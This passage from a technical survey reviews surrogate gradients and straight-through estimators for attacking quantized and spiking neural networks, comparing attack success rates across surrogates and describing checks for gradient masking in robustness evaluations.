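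The proof relies on the fact that, in this problem, with enough data, the surrogate gradient pushes each latent variable towards the correct value of its own bit, whatever the other bits are. XOR lacks this property because the right value of x depends on y. When the STE alternates between 00 and 11, the average of the bits is (0.5, 0.5), and rounding that average doesn't give a solution either.

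Jeong and colleagues also show that when the training labels contain noise, the weights can reach the correct values and then change again. The surrogate gradient is not zero at the correct values, so the latent variables keep drifting until a bit flips. In their experiments, the guarantees failed for some non-Gaussian data, although normalising the data improved the results.

Ichikawa and colleagues analyse linear regression with rounded weights and rounded Gaussian inputs, in the limit of very many weights. The error typically stays on a plateau and then drops sharply, and the length of the plateau depends on the range of values the rounding allows. The attack on XOR from (0.001, 0) had a similar plateau, but the saddle caused that one, and the plateau in the regression may have a different cause.

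A result without any assumption of Gaussian inputs comes from Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*. The network has one layer of threshold units with fixed output weights of 1 or −1 (up to scale), and training uses the identity as the surrogate. If all trained weights start at zero, every unit's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector u. With enough units on each side, the updates to u are exactly gradient steps on the loss

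max(0, −y · (u · x))

where x is the input and y, either 1 or −1, is its correct label. This loss is convex, so it has no false optima or saddles. The identity is thus a sound choice here even though it is unstable in the network that Yin's group studied. Ying trains only one layer, and the zero start reduces the network to a linear classifier.

On XOR, no loss function has the STE's slopes as its gradient. Suppose the two latent variables start at (0.4, 0). According to the STE slopes, raising the first to 0.6 increases the loss by 0.2, and then raising the second to 0.2 reduces it by 0.2, for a total change of 0. In the opposite order, each step increases the loss by 0.2, for a total change of 0.4. A real loss would change by the same amount in either order, because both routes start and end at the same points.

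### Many surrogates that behave like the STE

Researchers have proposed at least 15 custom slopes for rounding weights, usually to make the surrogate resemble rounding more closely. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro et al., 2024) argues that this effort is mostly unnecessary. It proves that a large class of these surrogates trains a network almost the same way as the identity, after a change to the learning rate and initial weights.

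The idea is that a shallow slope has the same effect as a longer distance. Where the slope is 0.1, a latent variable moves a tenth as far per step as it would with the identity, so it behaves like an identity latent variable with ten times as far to go. For a single threshold at w₀, a latent variable at w corresponds to an identity latent variable at

M(w) = w₀ + ∫ ds / q(s), integrated from w₀ to w

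where q is the slope of the custom surrogate. In this case, the learning rate needs no adjustment.

The formula explains the step counts in the earlier table. For a distance of 1, the integral is 4.35 for a sigmoid of sharpness 1 and about 220 for a sharpness of 10. With steps of 0.1, the identity covers those distances in 44 and about 2,200 steps. Since the sigmoid and identity versions cross the threshold at almost the same time, the model receives the same bits and returns the same gradients for both.

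Schoenbauer and colleagues prove a stronger result for Adam, a training method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This division mostly cancels out a slope that changes slowly, so neither the learning rate nor the initial weights need to change. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the match at the input is exact and holds for steps of any size.

The theorems require that the surrogate's slope never fall below some positive number and never change abruptly. They also require a small learning rate, because each step adds an error proportional to its square. Many surrogates used in practice have zero slope in places, so the main theorems do not cover them, though Schoenbauer's group argues that its conclusions still hold.

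The results also apply only to rounded weights, not rounded activations, so they can be compatible with the ResNet-20 results, where accuracy ranged from 54% to 91% depending on the surrogate. Those surrogates replaced activations inside the network, where changing the slope alters the balance between paths in a way that no change to the starting values can undo.

The *FleXOR* comparison is harder to classify. Its stored bits are weights, and its final surrogate multiplies the correct XOR slope by a positive factor that depends only on xᵢ. If its STE baseline used the identity only for the signs and kept the correct XOR slope, changing the initial weights and learning rate might close much of the gap. If the baseline used the identity for the whole gate, its gradient directions were wrong and those changes would not help.

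### Why training results carry over only in part

Schoenbauer et al.'s result is the easiest to apply to attacks. An attack with plain gradient steps updates a latent variable by the same rule that training uses to update a rounded weight, but with the model's loss on one input instead of a dataset. The main difference is that attacks usually clip latent variables to [0, 1], which the theorems do not cover.

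Yin's guarantee is harder to apply to attacks because it relies on averaging over inputs. An attacker typically works on one input with fixed weights, so there is no averaging to smooth out the jumps in the loss. Yin and colleagues report that the loss falls only roughly along the surrogate gradient when there are few samples, and becomes smoother as their number grows. An attacker can get some averaging back by drawing the bits at random, or by looking for one change that works on many inputs.

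Instability matters less in an attack than in training. Training has to end with good weights, so a method that reaches a good minimum and then drifts away has failed. An attacker needs only one successful input and can stop at the first success or save the best input so far. Long plateaus matter more in an attack, because it often has only a few dozen or a few hundred steps, while training may run for hundreds of thousands and can wait them out.

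Training and attacks also start at different distances from the threshold. In one *FleXOR* experiment, the real numbers behind the stored bits began at random values of about 0.001, with the threshold at 0 and a sharpness of 100. The surrogate's slope at that distance is about 99, so every bit could change early in training. An attack on a binary input usually starts from the original bits, which puts each latent variable 0.5 from its threshold. With the same surrogate, the slope would be indistinguishable from zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the attack would never flip a bit.

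## Spiking networks: measured effects of the surrogate's shape

The most detailed measurements of how a surrogate's shape affects an attack come from attacks on spiking networks. These networks have a threshold in almost every layer, so every gradient attack on them needs surrogates. Several groups have repeated the same attack with different surrogates.

### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron stores a number called its membrane potential. At each time step, the potential shrinks by a fixed factor and the neuron adds its weighted inputs. If the potential reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike (a 1) and resets the potential to 0. Otherwise it sends a 0. In symbols,

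v(t) = τ · v(t−1) · (1 − s(t−1)) + input(t), with s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ θ and 0 otherwise

where v is the potential, τ the leak factor, s the output and θ the threshold. With τ = 0.5 and θ = 1, a neuron with a constant input behaves as follows.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, input 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Output, input 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential, input 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
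| Output, input 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the input from 0.6 to 0.7 adds a spike and changes the timing, but raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the output, so the true slope is 0. This problem arises in the backward pass at every neuron and every time step. One network attacked in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023) has 286,720 neurons and runs for eight time steps, so a single image passes through about 2.3 million thresholds.

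Spiking neurons need surrogates whatever the input is. This is usually the attacker's only difficulty with photographs, because most networks take in the same real-valued pixels at every time step (direct coding). If the input is binary frames from an event camera, the attacker must also turn a real-valued gradient into bit flips. Most of the measurements use photographs, so they test only the neurons' surrogates.

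### The shapes

The table gives common surrogate slopes for a neuron whose potential is at a distance z from its threshold.

| Surrogate | Slope | z = 0 | z = 0.4 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 1 if \|z\| < 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | max(0, 1 − \|z\|) | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.3 · e^(−\|z\|) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Arctan | 1 / (1 + π²z²) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
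| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the surrogates except the identity also come in wider and narrower versions. The rectangle and triangle give no weight to neurons far from their thresholds. The arctan surrogate, which is the slope of a smooth arctan step, has a sharp peak like the triangle but gives those neurons a little weight.

### One attack with seven surrogates

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) varied only the surrogate in the backward pass of one attack, Auto-PGD. This version of PGD adds momentum and reduces its step size when the loss stops rising fast enough. They ran it on 1,000 correctly classified images each from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and on 2,000 from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

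The table gives success rates in per cent against undefended networks. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on the CIFAR sets and 0.0062 on ImageNet. Most surrogates came close to 100% on ImageNet at the larger limit. The converted network is an ordinary network whose units the designers replaced with spiking neurons.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, directly trained | CIFAR-100, directly trained | CIFAR-10, converted | ImageNet, directly trained |
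|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 94.6 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 79.7 |
| Bell curve | 90.6 | 97.7 | 93.1 | 69.9 |
| Triangle | 89.9 | 98.2 | 93.5 | 72.5 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 | 77.4 | 41.7 | 61.2 |
| Rectangle | 75.1 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 43.8 |
| Exponential | 19.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 | 81.2 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 | 19.7 | 83.5 | 67.4 |

Arctan did best in most of the CIFAR tests, though on one other network the triangle beat it by less than a point. The exponential was among the worst on CIFAR and the best on ImageNet. An evaluator who tried only the exponential on the first network would have concluded that the network withstood 80% of attacks.

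Each surrogate was tested at only one width and height, so these results reflect those settings as well as the shapes. The exponential's poor results on CIFAR may therefore come from its settings. Its printed formula presumably contains a misprint, because it has the exponential in the denominator, which would make the slope grow with distance from the threshold.

The choice of surrogate also affected how often attacks succeeded against networks with adversarial training. HIRE, a defence that adds noise to the input during training, came with its own surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD succeeded 98.5% of the time with that surrogate and 31.3% with the exponential. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 68.0% of the time with HIRE's surrogate and 95.9% with the triangle. Against the most robust of the four defences, which used extra training images from a generative model, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded between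 34.1% and 56.0% of the time, depending on the surrogate.

Xu and colleagues contrast this strong effect with earlier findings that many surrogates train spiking networks about equally well. A likely reason for the difference is that training adjusts the weights to suit whatever surrogate it uses, while an attacker cannot change them.

### When the attacker cannot see the training surrogate

A trained spiking network doesn't need its surrogate to classify inputs, so the chip that runs it does not store the slope of the surrogate that the designers used in training. An attacker who takes the chip out of a device can read the weights, connections and thresholds, but not that slope. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of invisible surrogate gradients.

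They also found that knowing the training surrogate may not help much. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different surrogates, then attacked each version with single-step FGSM and changes of up to 8/255. The rectangles in this table differ in reach, the distance from the threshold at which the slope drops to 0. The last column shows the group's own potential-dependent surrogate.

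| Training surrogate | Accuracy without attack | Success with the training surrogate | Success with arctan | Success with the potential-dependent surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, reach 0.5 | 94.58 | 29.25 | 65.35 | 79.85 |
| Rectangle, reach 1 | 94.72 | 52.36 | 68.56 | 79.56 |
| Rectangle, reach 2 | 93.25 | 73.03 | 59.41 | 84.68 |
| Triangle | 95.01 | 36.31 | 68.09 | 79.77 |
| Arctan | 94.67 | 66.91 | 66.91 | 82.07 |

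The accuracies differ by less than two points, which supports the claim that the surrogate's shape matters little in training. But an attack on the network trained with the triangle surrogate succeeds nearly twice as often when it uses the arctan surrogate instead of the triangle.

The potential-dependent surrogate takes its width from the network under attack. Its derivation imagines nudging a neuron's potential up and down by a random amount and checking whether the output changes. If the nudges follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average estimate of the slope is a bell curve centred on the threshold. Lun and colleagues set σ to the measured spread of the potentials in that part of the network and move the curve upwards by b:

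slope = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp( −(v − θ − b)² / (2σ²) ), with b = σ/2

A layer with widely spread potentials therefore gets a wide, flat surrogate. Neurons fire rarely, so most potentials are below the threshold. Without the shift, silent neurons dominate the gradient, and the attack mostly pushes them toward firing. With σ = 1, the unshifted curve gives a slope of 0.35 to neurons 0.5 above and 0.5 below the threshold. The shift raises the slope to 0.40 for the neurons above and lowers it to 0.24 for those below.

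The bell curve follows from the derivation only when a potential is near its average, and the size of the shift was chosen by experiment. The new surrogate also has less of an advantage in longer attacks. Against the network trained with a rectangle of reach 1, PGD succeeded 99.81% of the time with the training surrogate and 100% with the new one. The gap stayed large against an adversarially trained version, where the rates were 28.23% with the training surrogate and 62.16% with the new one.

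Some attacks avoid assigning a slope to each spike. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, observed that information passes between layers of deep spiking networks mostly through firing rates, and based their attack on those rates. A later method, HART, combines firing rates with spike timing. At the smaller limit of 2/255, PGD with HART beat the potential-dependent surrogate on a CIFAR-100 network, 86.95% to 78.50%.

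### Flipping bits in event frames

For binary event frames, Lun and colleagues combine their surrogate with a method for choosing flips, the sparse dynamic attack. Its loss is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, so the attack succeeds when the loss reaches 0. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and keep only the bits whose flip should lower the loss. A slope of −2 favours switching on a bit that is 0, but rules out a bit that is already 1.
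2. Take the 10 bits with the steepest slopes in the first round, 20 in the second, and so on.
3. Flip each of these bits alone, run the network, and measure the actual change in the loss.
4. Apply all the flips that did not raise the loss. If the network still answers correctly, return to step 1.
5. After a success, sort the flips by measured effect and undo as many of the weakest as possible.

The gradient narrows the search, and the individual tests correct its errors. Step 5 finds the cut-off by binary search, so 300 flips need about nine runs of the network. Binary search is reliable here only if, once undoing some flips breaks the attack, undoing more does not repair it. Flips that interfere with each other can violate this condition, so the final set may not be the smallest possible.

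The group tested 100 inputs from each of three event-camera datasets, with no limit on the number of flips. SpikeFool, an earlier attack, finds sparse fractional changes and rounds them.

| Dataset | SpikeFool success | SpikeFool median flips | Sparse dynamic success | Sparse dynamic median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97% | 356 | 100% | 171 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | 69% | 1,908 | 100% | 769.5 |
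| CIFAR10-DVS (filmed photographs) | 100% | 491 | 100% | 303 |

On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the 327,680 input bits. Most of its advantage came from how it chose which bits to flip. Gradient selection alone reached 69%. A better loss, the individual tests and the removal step raised this to 78%, and the potential-dependent surrogate added four percentage points.

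With the same potential-dependent surrogate, SpikeFool succeeded 8% of the time under the 800-flip limit on CIFAR10-DVS, compared with 70% with the training surrogate. A surrogate that works well with one method of choosing flips can therefore fail with another.

Attackers can also change when events occur, which *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) studies. In binary frames, moving one event to an empty position in another frame takes two flips, one off and one on.

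### Attacking Poisson-coded images through the firing rate

Some networks turn a photograph into bits by Poisson coding. At each time step, a pixel sends a 1 with a probability equal to its brightness, so a pixel at 0.6 might send 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 over five steps. The attacker cannot choose these bits, but can change how often the pixel sends a 1 by changing its brightness. Raising the brightness to 0.63 increases the expected number of 1s in five steps from 3 to 3.15.

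A bit's average value equals the pixel's brightness, so the slope of that average with respect to brightness is 1. The attacker can therefore add up the gradients at the pixel's five bits and treat the sum as the gradient with respect to brightness. If the gradients are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.7 and the attacker brightens the pixel.

Özdenizci and Legenstein use a related method, published by Sharmin and colleagues in 2020, that replaces the encoder's missing derivative with gradients from the first convolutional layer. Each draw gives a different gradient, so they average over two draws per step.

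Poisson coding makes attacks less successful. In experiments by Lun and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 fooled a Poisson-coded CIFAR-10 network at most 42.30% of the time, compared with 100% for the same architecture with direct coding. Poisson coding also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 94.72% to 76.98%. Some of the apparent protection may come from noisy gradients, which an attacker could improve by averaging over more Poisson draws.

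### Running many surrogates on each image

Since no surrogate works best everywhere, an evaluator can try many. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked every test image 19 times, using triangular surrogates of five widths, rectangular surrogates of five widths, six versions of the exponential, the identity, a rate-based gradient, and a version that treats spiking neurons as ReLUs. They counted an image as robust only if all 19 attacks failed.

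The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images two networks still classified correctly after FGSM with changes of up to 8/255, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. SNN-RAT is an earlier defence that trains the spiking network directly on adversarial examples. The other network is the paper's own, converted from an adversarially trained non-spiking network and then fine-tuned.

| Surrogate | SNN-RAT | Converted network |
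|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74 | 92.14 |
| Triangle, reach 0.5 | 82.20 | 39.25 |
| Triangle, reach 1 (used in training) | 45.01 | 53.61 |
| Triangle, reach 2 | 39.27 | 74.36 |
| Exponential, 0.3 · e^(−\|z\|) | 36.91 | 69.65 |
| Rate-based | 51.46 | 41.33 |
| Identity | 90.14 | 90.74 |
| All 19 | 32.80 | 33.94 |

The narrow triangle was the best single surrogate against the converted network but nearly useless against SNN-RAT. The exponential was the best against SNN-RAT, although it did badly on CIFAR-10 in *Attacking the Spike*.

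The identity hardly worked on either network, although it is a good substitute for a single preprocessing step. In a spiking network it replaces every threshold, so its errors can build up from layer to layer.

The surrogate's height also mattered, even though FGSM uses only the sign of the input gradient. Raising the exponential's height from 0.3 to 1 at the same width increased SNN-RAT's accuracy under attack from 36.91% to 41.63%, possibly because a neuron's reset creates extra paths through time, and the height changes their weight relative to shorter paths.

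The combined attack removed much more of the apparent robustness under 20-step PGD. The next table gives accuracy under attack for networks converted from ordinary networks with three kinds of adversarial training. The last column gives the accuracy of the ordinary networks under ordinary PGD before conversion.

| Dataset and original training | Training surrogate only | All 19 | Ordinary network |
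|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 37.42 | 13.18 | 21.15 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 62.03 | 19.65 | 32.94 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 49.90 | 17.79 | 27.54 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 12.56 | 7.64 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 12.97 | 7.79 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 14.27 | 8.90 | 14.72 |

On CIFAR-10, attacking with all 19 surrogates instead of the training surrogate alone lowered the spiking networks' accuracy by a further 24 to 42 percentage points. The spiking networks had looked far more robust than the ordinary networks they came from, but looked less robust once all 19 were used. The comparison is not exact, because the spiking networks faced 19 attempts per image and the ordinary ones faced one. The method also lowered SNN-RAT's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD from 21.16% to 13.47%.

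Later evaluations also attack with more than one surrogate. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) combine triangle, sigmoid, arctan and rate-based attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses a larger set and notes that several robustness studies still test only the surrogate used in training.

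### A different sharpness for every neuron

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent evaluation, adapts a single surrogate instead of running many. It sets the surrogate's sharpness separately for each neuron and time step, and updates it as the attack changes the image.

They measure how far the gradient has vanished by the share of the surrogate's total area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does. This share, G, is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. For an arctan surrogate with sharpness α, at a distance d from the threshold, it is

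G = (2/π) · arctan(παd/2)

The attacker sets a limit A on the average value of G and chooses the sharpest surrogate that respects it:

α = (2 / (πm)) · tan(πA/2)

where m is the neuron's average distance from its threshold during the attack. With A = 0.87, a neuron at an average distance of 0.5 gets a sharpness of 6.1, and one at a distance of 2 gets 1.5. The limit holds because G rises more and more slowly with distance, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average distance. In practice, the attack keeps a running estimate of m and lowers the sharpness slightly when the distance fluctuates.

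On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255 succeeded 75.38% of the time with the training surrogate and 84.06% with the adaptive one. A new optimiser, which scales the step for each pixel, raised the success rate to 88.44% with the adaptive surrogate but did not improve it with the training surrogate (75.11%).

The potential-dependent surrogate reached 69.31% in the same test, below the training surrogate, which contradicts the earlier results. Wang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to attack length, since the earlier comparisons used only 10 PGD steps and may have favored surrogates that raise the loss quickly at first. The two groups also tested different networks, so attack length may not be the only reason.

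In another experiment, they separated the effect of the surrogate's shape from that of its sharpness. For each of five shapes, they used the new optimiser on CIFAR-10 to compare the adaptive method with the best single sharpness for the whole network.

| Shape | Best fixed sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 84.04 | 88.44 |
| Sigmoid | 81.89 | 89.30 |
| Bell curve | 81.29 | 89.46 |
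| Triangle | 81.07 | 89.53 |
| Rectangle | 77.90 | 86.82 |

When each shape uses its best fixed sharpness, the best and worst differ by about six points, compared with 77 in *Attacking the Spike*. With adaptive sharpness, the gap falls below three points and arctan is no longer the best. The networks and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the earlier gap came from poorly matched sharpness.

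The largest gain was against parallel spiking neurons, which have no fixed threshold or reset. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 78.62% with the training surrogate to 98.56%. HART did slightly better than the method on Poisson-coded networks (63.60% compared with 62.84% on CIFAR-10).

These findings make it harder to judge claims that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets, a spiking design with shortcuts between layers, resist attacks about as well as several defended networks. It attributes this to sparse gradients and checks gradient size for signs of masking. But Xu and colleagues fooled an undefended network of this type on 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images with the arctan surrogate and only 64.3% with the sigmoid.

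*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to their thresholds as a key weakness of directly trained networks. These neurons are the easiest to flip with a small change to the input, and the paper proposes a training method that makes them less sensitive. Moving potentials away from the threshold would shrink the gradient from a fixed, narrow surrogate, so an attack on the retrained network may need a wider surrogate.

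Weak surrogates can also make a defence worse during training. According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial training for spiking networks typically creates adversarial examples with 5 to 10 PGD steps and the same surrogate used to train the network. The network then never adapts to stronger attacks, as with thermometer encoding.

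## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack fails, either no permitted set of flips changes the model's answer, or the attack missed one that does. The reported success rate is the same in both cases, so a poor surrogate makes a weak model look robust.

Some models do resist attack. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can sort 784-pixel black-and-white images into ten classes so that every class contains an image that stays in its class whichever 165 pixels are flipped. Thermometer encoding appeared to resist attack until BPDA reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

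A model masks its gradients when adversarial inputs exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, since a gradient can be partly useful.

### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Their list compares white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, with black-box attacks, which do not. The table restates each result for binary inputs.

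| Sign | Equivalent for bits |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Flipping the ten top-ranked bits together works more often than flipping them one by one with a new gradient each time |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Flips computed on another model, or found by trial, work more often than flips from the model's own gradient |
| Unlimited attacks fall short of 100% | Some inputs survive even when the attacker may flip every bit |
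| Random sampling finds adversarial inputs | Random flips within the budget work where the gradient attack failed |
| A larger limit doesn't raise success | Success stays level or falls as the flip budget grows |

If an attack can change any number of bits, it can turn the input into any other bit string, including one that the model puts in a different class. It should therefore succeed against any model that can output another class. Domain rules can create exceptions. For example, if an attacker can only add features, a monotone detector may correctly flag every program the attacker can reach. An evaluator can lift such rules for this test, because it is a test of the search and not of the resulting program. With no limit on changes, the σ-binary attack still failed on 5.44% of apps against PAD-SMA. If the attack could remove features as well as add them, the failures were due to the attack,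 because copying the features of an app that the detector classifies as benign would have worked.

Small flip budgets allow a complete search instead of random sampling. A 1,000-bit input has 1,000 single flips and 499,500 pairs, so about half a million runs cover every change of one or two bits. Three flips would take another 166 million runs.

A larger budget allows every set of flips that a smaller one does. If the attack succeeds less often as the budget grows, the search must be at fault, perhaps because it adds flips that cancel each other.

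*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) contains an early example of a black-box attack beating a white-box one. The paper proposed binarized networks as a defence. Most of the weights and activations in these networks are −1 or 1. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits after FGSM changed each pixel by up to 0.3. For the black-box attack, they trained a small substitute network to imitate the target.

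| Network | Attack using its own gradient | Attack using a substitute's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

As expected, attacks on the ordinary network did much more damage with its own gradient than with the substitute's. On the plain binarized network, the substitute's gradient did more damage, but a small scaling factor inside the network restored the expected order.

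A network can mask its gradients without showing every sign of masking. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested a binarized image classifier and found that extra steps did not help the gradient-based attack and that a black-box attack did better than the gradient-based one. But attack success rose with the size of the permitted change, as it would without masking.

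### Comparing outputs on valid inputs

These signs suggest that an attack is failing but not why. If the attack uses a replacement function, an evaluator can run the relaxed and real models on the same bit strings and check that the outputs match, apart from tiny numerical errors. If the models disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 300 will include at least one disagreement about 95% of the time.

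The result depends on how the evaluator chooses those inputs. Suppose the relaxed model computes OR as x + y, which is wrong only when both bits are 1, and each feature appears independently in 1% of programs. Only one program in 10,000 has both features, so a test on 300 real programs would miss the error 97% of the time. An attack that adds features could reach that combination within two flips. A better test set would contain random flips of the original input, within the budget, and every bit string that the attack visited.

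This check doesn't apply to a backward-only surrogate, because the forward pass already uses the real operation. It also can't detect bad slopes.

### Comparing gradients with real flips

To test the slopes, an evaluator compares the estimated effect of flipping bit i with the real effect:

estimated change = (1 − 2xᵢ) · ∂L/∂xᵢ

real change = L(x with bit i flipped) − L(x)

Suppose an attacker may add or remove three features, a, b and c. Each makes a program look more harmless, but a threshold unit h switches on when at least two are present and makes it look suspicious. The attacker's loss is

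L = a + b + c − 3h

and the program evades detection when L is at least 1. With the identity as the surrogate for the threshold, h has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature. The slope of L is then 1 − 3 = −2 at every bit.

| Program (a, b, c) | Flip | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Add a | −2 | 1 |
| 100 | Add b | −2 | −2 |
| 100 | Remove a | 2 | −1 |
| 110 | Add c | −2 | 1 |
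| 110 | Remove a | 2 | 2 |

At 000, adding any one of the three features evades the detector. But the estimates for all three are negative, so the attack adds none of them and the detector appears robust.

A narrower surrogate, in which h has a slope of 1 only when one or two features are present, corrects the slope of L at the starting point, 000, to 1. At 100 the slope is still −2, which is right for adding b but wrong for removing a. Both flips lower the real loss, so no single slope can be right for both.

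This check takes one run of the model per bit, so on a large input an evaluator would test only a sample of bits. Counting correct signs can be misleading when most flips hurt the attack. When Balkanski and colleagues attacked the open-source text recogniser Tesseract with an image of the word "idle", most single flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct word. If 90% of flips hurt an attack, a surrogate that always predicts harm gets 90% of the signs right but never finds a useful flip. The evaluator should therefore check whether flipping the top-ranked bits raises the loss, and by how much compared with flipping randomly chosen bits.

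### Changing the starting point, surrogate and attack

On the XOR gate, all four surrogates failed from (0, 0), but three succeeded from (0.1, 0). On spiking networks, using 19 surrogates instead of one lowered measured accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore repeat the attack with different starting points and surrogates, and count an input as robust only if every run fails.

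The software must also return any successful input it finds. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. An attack that alternates between a bit string that fools the model and one that doesn't would then succeed or fail depending on the number of steps.

Changing the attack itself can matter even more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Denoised Internal Models*, ran 42 attacks on several handwritten-digit classifiers, including one that first converts each image to black and white. The table gives accuracy when the total change to an image, measured as straight-line (ℓ2) distance, was at most 1.5.

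| Attack | Ordinary network | Network with black-and-white conversion |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30% | 76% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13% | 10% |
| Brendel–Bethge, which follows the boundary between classes | 12% | 8% |
| All ℓ2 attacks combined | 9% | 7% |

Under PGD alone, converting the inputs to binary appears to more than double robustness, but the combined attacks show no benefit. If the threshold is 0.5, flipping a fully black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, so the L2 limit of 1.5 allows 1.5² / 0.5² = 9 flips.

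The conversion did help when the attacker could change every pixel by at most 0.3. With it, the network kept 69% accuracy against all such attacks combined, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. This robustness is probably genuine, because a change of 0.3 cannot move a fully black or white pixel across a threshold of 0.5.

### Integer programming and IProp

Attacks that use no surrogate provide an independent comparison for those that do. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) compares two such attacks with repeated steps of FGSM. The inputs were greyscale images, so the only discrete operations were the thresholds inside the networks. For these, FGSM used a surrogate with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. Varying one pixel of an input to a small network produced very different output curves for the real network and its smooth approximation.

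One exact method represents the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities with a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold unit. A solver then searches for the permitted input change that most increases the target class's lead over the original class. Given enough time, it finds the best possible attack.

IProp, their faster method, starts at the last hidden layer and identifies the unit outputs that would favour the target class. It then solves a small integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that would produce as many of them as possible, and repeats this down to the pixels. Each round tries to correct only a few more units in the last hidden layer and keeps the new image only if the real network's output improves.

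The networks had two hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, or three to five layers of 100. With changes limited to 0.01 per pixel, the solver averaged 27 seconds per image on the network with two layers of 100 units and 777 seconds on the one with two layers of 200. At larger limits, most runs reached the 1,800-second cut-off.

Khalil and colleagues show their success rates only in bar charts, without exact numbers. IProp came close to the exact method on small networks with small input changes, and beat FGSM in nearly every setting. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM run often made it more successful, so the surrogate gradients were still somewhat useful.

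### When the output scores hide the gradient

Two years later, Gupta and Ajanthan showed that a gradient attack could fail on a binarized network even with a good surrogate. Attacks usually maximise cross-entropy, a loss whose slope approaches 0 as the probability that the model gives to the correct class approaches 1. Binarized networks can produce very large scores, which push this probability towards 1. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, a plain binarized network's scores were about four times as large as an ordinary network's.

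Suppose a model has two classes and the correct one leads by 120. Then

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e¹²⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵³

which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as 0 and the whole gradient is 0. Multiplying both scores by 0.05 reduces the lead to 6 and raises 1 − p to 0.0025. The class with the higher score stays the same, so the model's decisions don't change, but the attack now has a gradient.

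A factor that is too small also shrinks the gradient, because it multiplies every slope. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore propose two ways to choose the factor. The first estimates the average effect of small image changes on the scores, sets the factor so that this average is 1, and adjusts it again if p is still at least 0.99. The second tries 100 factors and picks the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image.

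The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, using the first method to rescale.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with 20 restarts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
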